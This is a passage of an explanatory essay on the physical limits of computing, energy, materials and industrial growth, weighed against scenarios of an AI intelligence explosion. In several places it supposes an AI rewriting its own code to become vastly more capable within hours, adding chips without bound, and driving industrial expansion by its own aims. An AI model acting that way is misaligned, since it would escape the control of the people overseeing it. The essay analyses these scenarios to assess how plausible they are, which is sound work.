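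Hossenfelder argues that counting calendar years understates how unusual the present stagnation in physics is. She is responding to people who say that long pauses are normal in the field. The number of physicists grew about a hundredfold between 1900 and 2000. At that rate, today's physicists would need about 14 months to do the work that took forty years a century ago. She says she isn't serious about the estimate, since people need time to understand each other's ideas however many physicists there are.

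The calculation would give the same result if physicists had already found everything within reach. Hossenfelder rejects that possibility because of gaps in known physics, such as dark matter and the mathematical conflict between particle physics and gravity. These gaps are evidence that there is more to find, but not that anyone can find it from existing data, which she acknowledges existing theories explain well. She wants physicists to work directly on the mathematical conflict. A similar approach has worked before. Albert Einstein reached general relativity largely by trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity.

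If Hossenfelder is right, the purpose of AI physicists matters, because a system rewarded for producing papers like those of the past forty years would make wrong predictions faster than people do. A system that worked patiently on hard mathematics, without regard to reputation, would be close to what she is asking for.

Philip Anderson worried that believing science is nearly finished could itself slow it down. In *Why Do They Leave Physics?*, Anderson (1999) called this belief "Horganism", a word he coined, and claimed that the people who controlled hiring and funding held it. If only routine work remains, it makes sense to fund only proposals that every referee likes and to hire only people every senior colleague approves. Imaginative young physicists then leave for business. Anderson's evidence was mostly his own impressions and one former student's job application, but the mechanism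 is plausible, and it would slow a field whether or not the belief was true.

The economists Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen blame the slowdown on citations. A new idea has few people working on it, so a paper about it attracts few citations at first, while an incremental paper in a crowded field attracts many. Scientists whose careers depend on citations will therefore avoid new ideas, even if plenty are available. *Academic Bubbles* (Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero, 2026) cites this work for the possibility that citation credit leads to overcrowding in established fields. Scientists seem to feel the pressure, since 69% in a Pew survey reported in Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* said that projects expected to give quick results have too much influence on the direction of research.

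### What AI tools have done to research so far

If careers and funding are the problem, AI could make it worse by helping scientists do more of the work that is already rewarded. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of this in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They trained a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025 used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, which describes the version in *Nature*, gives the citation figure as 4.85.

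To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many groups were working separately on the same popular result. The AI work was concentrated on topics with plentiful data, almost regardless of how much funding or attention those topics already had.

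This doesn't show that AI has narrowed science as a whole. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, and papers that share any method will probably resemble each other more than papers chosen at random. The most common methods included principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901, so the results are weak evidence about recent systems. Productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt new tools. The advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge they can't fully establish cause and effect.

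*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports the more favourable finding that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, though this depended on how researchers used it. Papers that adapted AI to a field's own problems were especially novel in what they studied. The two findings are compatible, since each paper can be unusual while the papers as a group concentrate on the same datasets. Hao and colleagues themselves found that an AI paper and the work citing it covered slightly more ground than other papers and the work citing them.

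In both studies, people chose the questions. An AI that chose its own wouldn't need tenure, so it could spend years on an idea that nobody cites. But whoever trains and pays for it will decide what counts as success, and they may well measure it by the number of papers. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, quotes a comparison with adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

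### From a slowdown to a ceiling

Slowing science is an unreliable sign that technology is near its ceiling, although the sceptical argument treats it as one. In the chip industry, if research productivity fell at its average rate throughout, it had already halved by 1981, yet the number of transistors on a chip rose another 90,000-fold by 2014. On that assumption, productivity fell just as steeply when the ceiling was far away as when it was closer.

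Fast progress can also mislead us into thinking a limit is far away. The delay on transatlantic messages fell faster than ever before in 1866, when the telegraph replaced the steamship, just as that progress ended. We have to calculate a limit to find out how near it is, because we can't infer this from the speed of progress.

A slowdown in one science is also weak evidence of a slowdown in the others. Particle physicists are looking for new basic laws, of which there may be only a few. Biologists and engineers study what the known laws allow, and the number of possible molecules, materials and machines is enormous. Hossenfelder writes in the comments under her review that she expects materials science and bioengineering to flourish whether or not Horgan is right. Another member of the 1996 panel, the chemist Dudley Herschbach, complained that Horgan's book had no chapter on the end of chemistry.

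Anderson accepted most of what the sceptics say about physics. In *A question no longer*, an essay for the website Edge, he asked whether this amounted to Horgan's end of science and answered, "Absolutely not." He thought that the work of understanding what the known laws produce had only just begun, and was probably harder than finding the laws.

The biologist Thomas Eisner, who was also on the panel, liked Horgan's book enough to assign it to his students. But he told Horgan it was wrong to equate science with the search for universal truths. Biologists spend much of their time on facts that hold for only a few species, such as how bats find their way by echo. CRISPR gene editing came from research of that kind.

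## How far is computing from its physical limits?

Physicists can calculate several of computing's limits directly from basic laws. By the best estimate, today's kind of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. Thermodynamics would allow a several-million-fold gain, but only with very different hardware. Quantum mechanics and gravity also limit computers, but no foreseeable machine will come near those limits.

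### What it costs to erase a bit

The Landauer limit comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who explained in 1961 why erasing information must produce heat. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whichever it was. Two possible states have become one. The basic laws of physics never merge states like this, because anyone who knew the exact state of every atom could in principle run the laws backwards and recover the past. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must therefore survive outside the cell, in the random motion of the surrounding atoms. Adding that much randomness to surroundings at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, slightly above room temperature,

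kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Running the chip colder lowers the minimum energy per erasure, but on Earth the energy needed for refrigeration cancels the saving. At 3 kelvin the minimum is a hundredth as large, and even a perfect refrigerator would need 99 joules of work to move each joule of heat from the chip to a room at 300 kelvin.

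Ordinary arithmetic constantly erases information. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps an 8-bit answer takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so nobody could recover the inputs from the answer alone.

Real switches also need more than the minimum energy. A conventional chip holds each bit in place with an energy barrier and loses that energy as heat when the bit changes. With a barrier of only kT ln 2, random thermal motion would flip the bit about half the time. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times that energy.

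### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle use arbitrarily little energy per step. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that such a reversible computer could still run any program. It saves every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards, which turns the saved results back into blanks and leaves only the original input and the answer.

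Reversible computing takes about twice as many steps and a lot of memory, but its biggest drawback is that it is slow. An ordinary chip charges a wire abruptly and then dumps the charge, losing the energy as heat. A reversible circuit raises the voltage gradually and then draws the charge back for reuse. Halving the speed of this process roughly halves the heat per operation. A chip that ran at a hundredth of the speed might use a hundredth of the energy per operation, but it would take a hundred such chips to do the same work in the same time.

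Slow, energy-efficient chips are a poor buy while chips cost more than the electricity to run them. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2023, at about $30,000, and the power to run it for five years at about $3,000. If robots ever made chips very cheaply, slow and efficient ones might become the better buy.

According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist thinks that the overhead of reversible computing cancels out any energy savings, and that most statistical physicists consider it unworkable. Engineers who build reversible circuits are more hopeful. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) discusses the technology's prospects and describes ordinary chips as fast approaching their practical limits.

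In 2026 the technology is still at the prototype stage. The start-up Vaire Computing has made a test chip that recovers some of the energy it uses, but AI data centres still run on chips that lose nearly all of it.

### How much room silicon has left

CMOS is the transistor technology inside nearly every processor. Ho and colleagues, who worked at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated how efficient it could become by adding up the two main uses of energy in a calculation, which are switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

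E = nQ + ncLV²

Here n is the number of transistors that switch and Q is the energy per switch. Each switch also charges at least one wire of length L. The wire's capacitance per metre, c, is the charge each metre takes per volt, and V is the chip's voltage.

A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time. That makes at least 30 switches, and circuits for control and reliability could raise the number to 3,000. The other quantities have wide ranges too. The middle of each range gives 300 switches at about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each and 300 wires at about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each, or 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules in all. At that rate, one joule would power about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up most of an AI's work). Ho and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random values from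 the ranges and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Their figure is lower because a high energy value for either the transistors or the wires is enough to make the total high.

The H100 achieved about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers. A 16-bit multiplication takes roughly 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the ceiling at 16 bits is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. Given the uncertainty, Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency could still improve 50 to 1,000 times. The efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years.

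The wires may be the harder part to improve. Their capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy 49-fold, but transistors don't switch off cleanly at that voltage. The estimate covers only the present kind of chip and leaves out reversible circuits, carbon nanotubes, signals carried by light, and designs that calculate inside the memory.

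Moore's Law is about the number of transistors on a chip, which is limited by the size of atoms. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats every half a nanometre. A "3-nanometre" chip is far from that scale. Its name is only a label, and its transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. An industry roadmap projects that this spacing will shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. Physical arguments suggest that transistors could be as small as 2.5 to 15 nanometres wide, which would fit roughly 10 to 370 times as many into the same area as on a "3-nanometre" chip. Stacking transistors in layers would add more without shrinking them, but it would be hard to remove heat from the inner layers.

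Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* put the ceiling for a single chip of the present type at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 32-bit numbers. According to NVIDIA, its current Rubin chip already reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁴, though it joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. On 4-bit numbers, which are often precise enough for AI, Rubin reaches 3.5 × 10¹⁶. Chip designers can't shorten the numbers much further, because each number needs at least one bit.

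### Limits that no machine will reach

In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change. A system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h clearly different states per second, where h is Planck's constant. Each step of a calculation needs at least one such change of state.

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, applied this limit to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop in 2000. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which permits

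4 × 9 × 10¹⁶ / (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

To reach that speed, the laptop would have to turn all its mass into energy and hold it in one litre at hundreds of millions of degrees.

In a real computer, nearly all of this energy remains in the mass of the atoms, so a fairer test counts only the energy used for computing. Even by that test, a switch that used only the Landauer minimum of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules could change state 1.7 × 10¹³ times a second, nearly 10,000 times the H100's clock rate.

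The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a similar limit on memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is now the speed of light. For a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, this Bekenstein bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. A kilogram of silicon that stored one bit per atom would hold 2 × 10²⁵ bits, 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less, so engineers would run out of atoms long before they reached the bound.

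Only a black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound, and black holes also limit how large a computer can grow. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Roberts imagines an AI that keeps adding chips to a single cluster. The cluster's mass grows in proportion to the number of chips, but its radius grows only with the cube root of that number, so at around 10³⁷ chips the cluster collapses under its own gravity into a black hole.

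By Roberts's figures for a server's weight and volume, such a cluster would weigh as much as 150 million Suns. Turning the whole Earth into servers would yield only about 4 × 10²³ chips. The argument also assumes the chips sit close together, so an AI could avoid the collapse by spreading them out, though messages between them would take longer.

The black-hole argument proves that no computer can be infinite, and Roberts, a physicist who works on AI, claims little more than that. He asks whether anything on a list of feared AI powers would be possible with 10³⁷ chips but not with 10³⁶. He sees no sign that the limit matters for answering questions or doing science. He concludes that physical limits probably make no practical difference to people who think of AI as a technology, even an incredibly transformative one, and matter only to those who imagine an infinitely powerful god. But Yudkowsky's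 bootstrapping story doesn't require infinite power, and the AI in it could run on far less than a planet's worth of chips.

Money would stop the cluster's growth much earlier. Roberts starts from a cost of $100 million for a leading cluster and multiplies it by ten for each generation. After six generations, a cluster would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output. This limits what people can spend, but how much computing they get for it also depends on how good chips and software become. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives caps on self-improvement from more ordinary quantities, such as a data centre's power supply and memory bandwidth.

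### Adding up the room for AI

Davidson and colleagues estimated how far AI could go before it met such limits, and published the estimate with the research organisation Forethought in March 2025. They measured the distance in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. If a new program gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles.

| Source of improvement | Room, in orders of magnitude | Where the figure comes from |
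|---|---|---|
| Chip technology | 2 with the present kind of chip, 6 near the Landauer limit | Energy per operation |
| Software | 12 | Comparison with human learning |
| More chips, powered on Earth | 5 | Electricity and sunlight |
| More chips, powered in space | 9 more | The Sun's entire output |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the Sun's whole output. Some parts of this sum are much more reliable than others.

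The figure for chips assumes that a FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. Eight are erased because two 8-bit inputs become one 8-bit output, and the rest are erased in intermediate steps. A joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits, so it could power 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues estimate that today's chips do 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

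NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips provide a check on that baseline. At peak speed the site performs 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second on 4-bit numbers. Dividing by its power of 10⁸ joules per second gives 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The table compares such figures with the CMOS ceiling from Ho and colleagues, adjusted for precision.

| Precision | Rubin site (FLOP per joule) | CMOS ceiling (FLOP per joule) | Room left |
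|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 340 times |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 170 times |
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 180 times |

The baseline of 10¹³ is therefore about right for 8-bit numbers, and correcting it changes the estimate from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 6.6. The estimate of two orders for the present kind of chip also still holds. On 16-bit numbers, the Rubin site is barely more efficient than a single H100. The comparison is a little unfair because the site also has to power its networks and cooling, but it suggests that much of the recent progress has come from using less precise numbers.

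The assumption of ten erasures is weaker. An ordinary multiplier also erases the intermediate results inside it, and Ho and colleagues count at least 30 switches for a 4-bit multiplication, each using well over the Landauer minimum energy. A chip could get down to ten erasures only by undoing its intermediate results instead of erasing them, which is largely what a reversible computer does. Engineers have some idea how to achieve the first two orders of magnitude of improvement, but the other four depend on technology that may never be practical.

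The 12 orders of magnitude for software are the largest gain estimated for Earth and have the weakest basis. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a human brain does 10²⁴ FLOP of computation in a lifetime of learning. They guessed that OpenAI would train GPT-6, which did not yet exist, with 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That is five orders of magnitude more than the brain uses. They added four to ten more because a designer could improve on the brain's algorithms and on what people spend their time learning. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

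The comparison is uncertain because estimates of the brain's computation vary by several orders of magnitude. The gap also depends on how much computation a company chooses to use for training. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the largest training run at the time of writing. That is only 50 times the human figure, so the same method would have given a gap of 1.7 orders of magnitude instead of five. The comparison also treats the AI and the person as equally capable, although a chatbot trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and some of the extra computation presumably goes toward learning from that text.

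The last four to ten orders of magnitude are a judgement, and that range spans a factor of a million. The software estimate isn't based on any law of physics, and Davidson and colleagues present the whole piece as a rough research note. If the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is about right, the comparison with people still shows that human-level learning is possible with that much computation, though evolution did some of the work in advance.

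Estimates of how far chip production could grow are mostly about energy. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, a share that could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. By a rough calculation, that would take half of all the sunlight that reaches the ground, so it is not a practical plan.

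*GATE* uses a tighter limit of 1% of the Earth's energy budget, about a hundred times what people use now. With that much energy, chips at the CMOS ceiling could perform 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, within a range from 8 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10⁴¹. Ho and colleagues calculate that with just the energy the world used in 2021, such chips could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP a year on 16-bit numbers, roughly ten billion times what it took to train GPT-4.

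A cautious reader could exclude the software figure, reversible hardware and outer space. That would still leave a factor of ten million, two orders of magnitude from better chips and five from more chips, though all that hardware would have to be built.

### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Yudkowsky estimates that physics allows a brain five million times as efficient as ours, by comparing the energy used in one synaptic operation with the minimum needed to erase one bit. The writer Jacob Cannell thinks that is the wrong comparison. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a machine of its kind and size.

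Cannell describes a synapse as doing something like multiplying two numbers, with a precision of up to 8 bits. It uses a flow of charged particles, whose random motion makes the result noisy. Random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of particles, so a precision of one part in 256 needs about 256², or 65,000, of them. Cannell puts the number at about 100,000. He estimates that this computation takes at least 0.1 to 1 watt across the whole brain, and that sending signals along the brain's wiring takes another 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's total use at about 10 watts and concludes that it wastes little.

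*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, argues that thermodynamics imposes none of these energy requirements. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Designers can multiply with digital circuits instead of noisy particles. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

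Yudkowsky's figure for a synaptic operation, 15,000 attojoules, is about 94,000 electronvolts. Dividing it by each side's minimum shows how much depends on what a synapse has to do:

| Task | Minimum energy (electronvolts) | Energy a synapse uses, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit | 0.018 | 5 million times |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally (the reply) | 0.32 | 300,000 times |
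| Multiply two 8-bit numbers with noisy particles (Cannell) | 6,000 | 16 times |

Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He considers reversible computing too remote to matter, with hardly anyone working on it. The post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* partly sided with him, finding the reply to him unconvincing because it relied on exotic hardware.

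The reply is right about thermodynamics, and physicists outside the dispute have said much the same. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and notes that living things sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Cannell's narrower claim about conventional machines is more plausible, but his minimum for wiring may be too high. He estimates that sending a bit one millimetre at 0.1 volts takes at least about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules). The most optimistic values in Ho and colleagues' ranges give about 0.2 femtojoules, without reversible circuits.

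Cannell cares about the brain's efficiency because of what it implies for an intelligence explosion. If the brain were a million times less efficient than it could be, hardware could improve a million-fold after AI had matched the brain, and an AI might make two decades of such progress in much less time. If the brain is already near the practical limit, matching it would leave little room for improvement.

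An AI can use far more power than a brain, which weakens this argument. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains at 10 watts each. Energy efficiency affects how much thinking costs, but the data centre's owner can pay for more of it.

Cannell has a better case on speed. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person because transistors switch so quickly. But a chip also has to fetch the strengths of a neural network's connections from memory, and a Rubin chip can read its entire memory only about 67 times a second. If a network as large as the brain needs 10¹⁵ bits, as Cannell assumes, it would fill about 430 such chips. If it had to read every connection at every step, it would run at about 67 steps a second, which is slower than the fastest neurons fire. Spreading it over ten times as many chips could make it up to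 ten times faster, until delays between the chips became the main problem. Physics doesn't forbid a speed-up of 10,000, but it would probably need a different design from the machines in today's data centres, perhaps one that keeps the connection strengths inside the processor.

Cannell mainly argues against the scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable within hours or days on its existing hardware. Better chips couldn't help in that time, so the gain would have to come from software. He expects limited room for improvement there too, but admits this argument is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about energy.

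## How far are energy, materials and manufacturing from their physical limits?

Computer chips can still improve a lot, but an AI would also need motors, metals, power stations and factories to change the physical world. Vinding points out that many of these have little room left to improve. Electric pumps and motors already turn about 90% of the energy they use into useful work, and the best solar cells convert over 40% of the light they receive into electricity. Nobody can make such machines ten times more efficient, and Vinding gives this as one reason he doesn't expect explosive economic growth.

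His examples are correct, and others are easy to find. But an economy can also grow by building more motors, or building them faster and more cheaply.

### Efficiency limits, one technology at a time

| Technology | Good performance today | Physical ceiling | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas power station | 64% | 84% | 1.3 times |
| Electric motor | 80–90% | 100% | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
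| White LED bulb | 210 lumens per watt | 250–370 lumens per watt | 1.2 to 1.8 times |
| Solar cell, silicon only | 28% | 29% | 1.05 times |
| Solar cell, several stacked materials | 48% | 87% | 1.8 times |
| Wind turbine | 45–50% | 59% | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| Strength of carbon fibre | 8 gigapascals | 130 gigapascals | 16 times |

The best gas power stations run their turbines at about 1,900 kelvin and use the exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine as well. With surroundings at 300 kelvin, the second law of thermodynamics allows them to turn at most 1 − 300/1,900, or 84%, of the heat into work. A wind turbine can capture at most 16/27, or 59%, of the wind's energy, a limit the physicist Albert Betz worked out about a century ago. Taking all the energy would stop the air, which would then block the wind behind it.

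Silicon solar cells waste light because some colours carry too little energy for silicon to absorb and pass through, while others carry more than it can use and the excess becomes heat. Researchers have converted more than 40% of sunlight's energy into electricity by stacking materials that each absorb different colours. Those record cells are small and sit under lenses that concentrate the sunlight. Ordinary rooftop panels convert 20% to 25%.

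In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy put motors at 80% to 90% of their theoretical limit and LEDs at a third of theirs. The LED figure is out of date, since the best household bulbs now give 210 lumens per watt. A candle gives well under one lumen per watt, so lighting has become about a thousand times more efficient, but its efficiency cannot double again. Murphy warns that a long run of improvement in lamps can give the mistaken impression that it will continue.

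Material strength is the exception in the table. The ceiling is the strength of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Researchers at Columbia University measured that strength in 2008 on flawless pieces a few micrometres across. Large objects break at their worst flaw, so carbon fibre reaches only a sixteenth of it. A way to make large objects with almost no flaws would be a major advance and would need no new physics.

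The energy needed to make materials, however, has little room to fall. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, compares the energy used to make 123 materials with the thermodynamic minimum for each. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum, and this ratio has barely changed in decades. Titanium makers still use an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. Most of the energy used to make copper goes into crushing rock, about 200 tonnes for each tonne of metal.

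Vinding is largely right about efficiency. Murphy reached a similar view in *Can Economic Growth Last?*, a 2011 post on his blog, Do the Math. About two-thirds of American energy went through heat engines, which he thought could not become much more than twice as efficient. He expected society as a whole to become about twice as efficient, and granted that others might estimate a factor of three or four.

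### Cost and new functions

Solar panels show that a technology can improve far more in price than in efficiency. Adjusted for inflation, their price fell from roughly $100 per watt in 1976 to about 40 cents in 2019, a 250-fold drop. Typical efficiency only about doubled over the same period, so nearly all of the price drop came from cheaper manufacturing.

Engineers can also get around a machine's limit by using a different kind of machine. By Do the Math's figures, a petrol engine turns about 20% of its fuel's energy into motion, while a battery and an electric motor together deliver about 70% of the energy used for charging. No redesign of the petrol engine could match that. If the electricity comes from a fossil-fuel power station, however, the electric figure falls to 25%, because the station has heat-engine losses too. Some jobs, such as heating the water for a shower or pushing a ship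 across an ocean, need a certain amount of energy whatever machine does them.

Other inventions do something that no earlier machine did. People don't measure a vaccine by how close it is to a theoretical maximum, so Vinding's argument doesn't apply to it.

### How much bigger could industry get?

Sunlight delivers 1,360 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere. The Earth's disc covers about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the planet receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. People use about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts by Murphy's figure, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. Clouds, ice and air reflect nearly 30% of the sunlight, and most of the rest falls on the sea. Covering all the land on Earth with the solar panels in Binder's study would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, some 330 times what people use now.

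Murphy reads the same numbers as a warning. Energy use has typically grown by 2% to 3% a year over the past century. At 2.3%, it grows tenfold every hundred years. In about 400 years, people would need all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, and in 1,300 years they would need the Sun's entire output. After another 1,100 years, they would need the output of every star in the galaxy, although even light takes 100,000 years to cross it. Murphy uses this calculation to show that growth in energy use has to stop, not to predict that it will continue. He thinks it may stop within decades, as fossil fuels run down.

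Heat sets another limit, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Murphy calculates the Earth's average temperature as

T = [(F(1 − α) + p) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

Here F is the sunlight reaching the Earth, 1,360 watts per square metre, α is the share of it that the Earth reflects (0.293), and σ is the constant relating temperature to radiated heat, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The heat that people add is p, now about 0.14 watts per square metre of the Earth's disc. The 33 degrees are the natural greenhouse effect. With today's value of p, the formula gives 288 kelvin, or 15°C. A hundred times as much human heat would raise the temperature to 16°C, a thousand times to 24°C, and 3,000 times to 39°C. The real warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

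These temperatures apply when the energy comes from burning fuel or from nuclear fission or fusion, which add heat to the Earth. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so an economy that ran on them could grow much further before it overheated the planet.

Murphy also argues that the economy can't keep growing for long after its physical side stops growing. Suppose food, energy and materials make up half of the economy. If they stay constant while the rest drives total growth of 2.3% a year, their share falls to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. Everything people need to stay alive would cost next to nothing, and one rich person could buy it all and raise the price. He concludes that growth would probably end within a century of reaching the physical limit. This argument is plausible, but it applies only once the limit is reached, and his own figures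 imply that enormous growth is possible before then.

Minerals might run short sooner. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder lists what his solar power system would need at each scale. At about five times present energy use, it would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine, so he suggests using other cell designs and extracting minerals from seawater. His table implies that known copper resources would run out at about 90 times present energy use, since the system would need 884 million tonnes for 10¹⁵ watts and those resources are 1,500 million tonnes. This is earlier than he writes in the text, where copper becomes a problem only once panels cover most of the land. Beyond that limit, engineers would have to find more copper or replace some of it with aluminium, as they already do in power lines.

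### Factories that build more factories

The bootstrapping scenario requires industrial growth to be fast as well as large. *The industrial explosion* sketches three stages in which this might happen. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output perhaps tenfold. Then robots take over the remaining jobs, including building robots and factories, so each round of construction enlarges the workforce for the next. Finally, the machines shrink to molecular size.

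The essay's estimate of one doubling a year is based partly on figures for American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output had gone into more buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Better management by AI might halve that to about one year.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) does the calculation in much more detail. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as electricity for aluminium smelters and aluminium for aircraft. He assumes that robots and computers replace all human labour and that industry reinvests everything it makes. Output then doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants replaced fossil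 fuels, each doubling would take closer to two years.

Binder argues that the economy grows more slowly today because nobody can manufacture workers. Extra factories would have no one to run them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. His calculation uses American production methods from 2017 and assumes no new technology. It doesn't depend on motors becoming more efficient, so Vinding's efficiency limits can't refute it.

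Vinding takes another objection from the technologist Ramez Naam. Intel has long used its own chips to design better ones, yet its growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding adds that even a million times as many software engineers would soon have to wait for hardware and energy. But Intel's design process always depended on human employees, and Binder's assumption removes them. Binder also tries to measure the bottlenecks Vinding has in mind. Binder's tables suggest that energy and hardware would limit growth to a doubling every year or two, which is far faster than the present rate.

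The start would be slower because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Others doubt that anyone would build so much. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the work in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and the person who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. A reader of *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, the first post in Binder's series, asked who would buy the output if robots had taken everyone's wages. Binder answers such worries by arguing that giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's output, and that rival countries would keep investing to avoid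 falling behind. Ten times is far short of 330, so the later doublings would need some other motive, such as military competition or an AI's own aims.

Davidson and colleagues thought solar power on Earth could support at most about a 3,000-fold expansion of industry, which is about 11.6 doublings. Reaching that ceiling would take about 350 years at Murphy's 2.3% a year, nearly 12 years at one doubling a year, and nearly 12 weeks at one doubling a week. In each case, industry would have grown only 55-fold halfway through that time, so most of the expansion would come near the end.

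The economist Robin Hanson has suggested, based on past accelerations in economic growth, that the world economy may one day double every week or two. Vinding doubts this, but he accepts that such an economy would reach its limits within a century or two. A limit on growth doesn't rule out explosive growth up to that limit.

### How short could a doubling be?

Energy sets one limit on the speed of copying. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it takes ten days to produce the energy used to make it. Even if nothing else limited production, a stock of such panels would take at least about a week to double (ten days multiplied by ln 2, or 0.69).

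Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. An economy that doubled every few months would not need panels to last that long. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder designs a panel that is little more than a thin plastic film and lasts one year. A system of these panels, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line, would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. If every material in the system took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy to make, that would fall to about three days.

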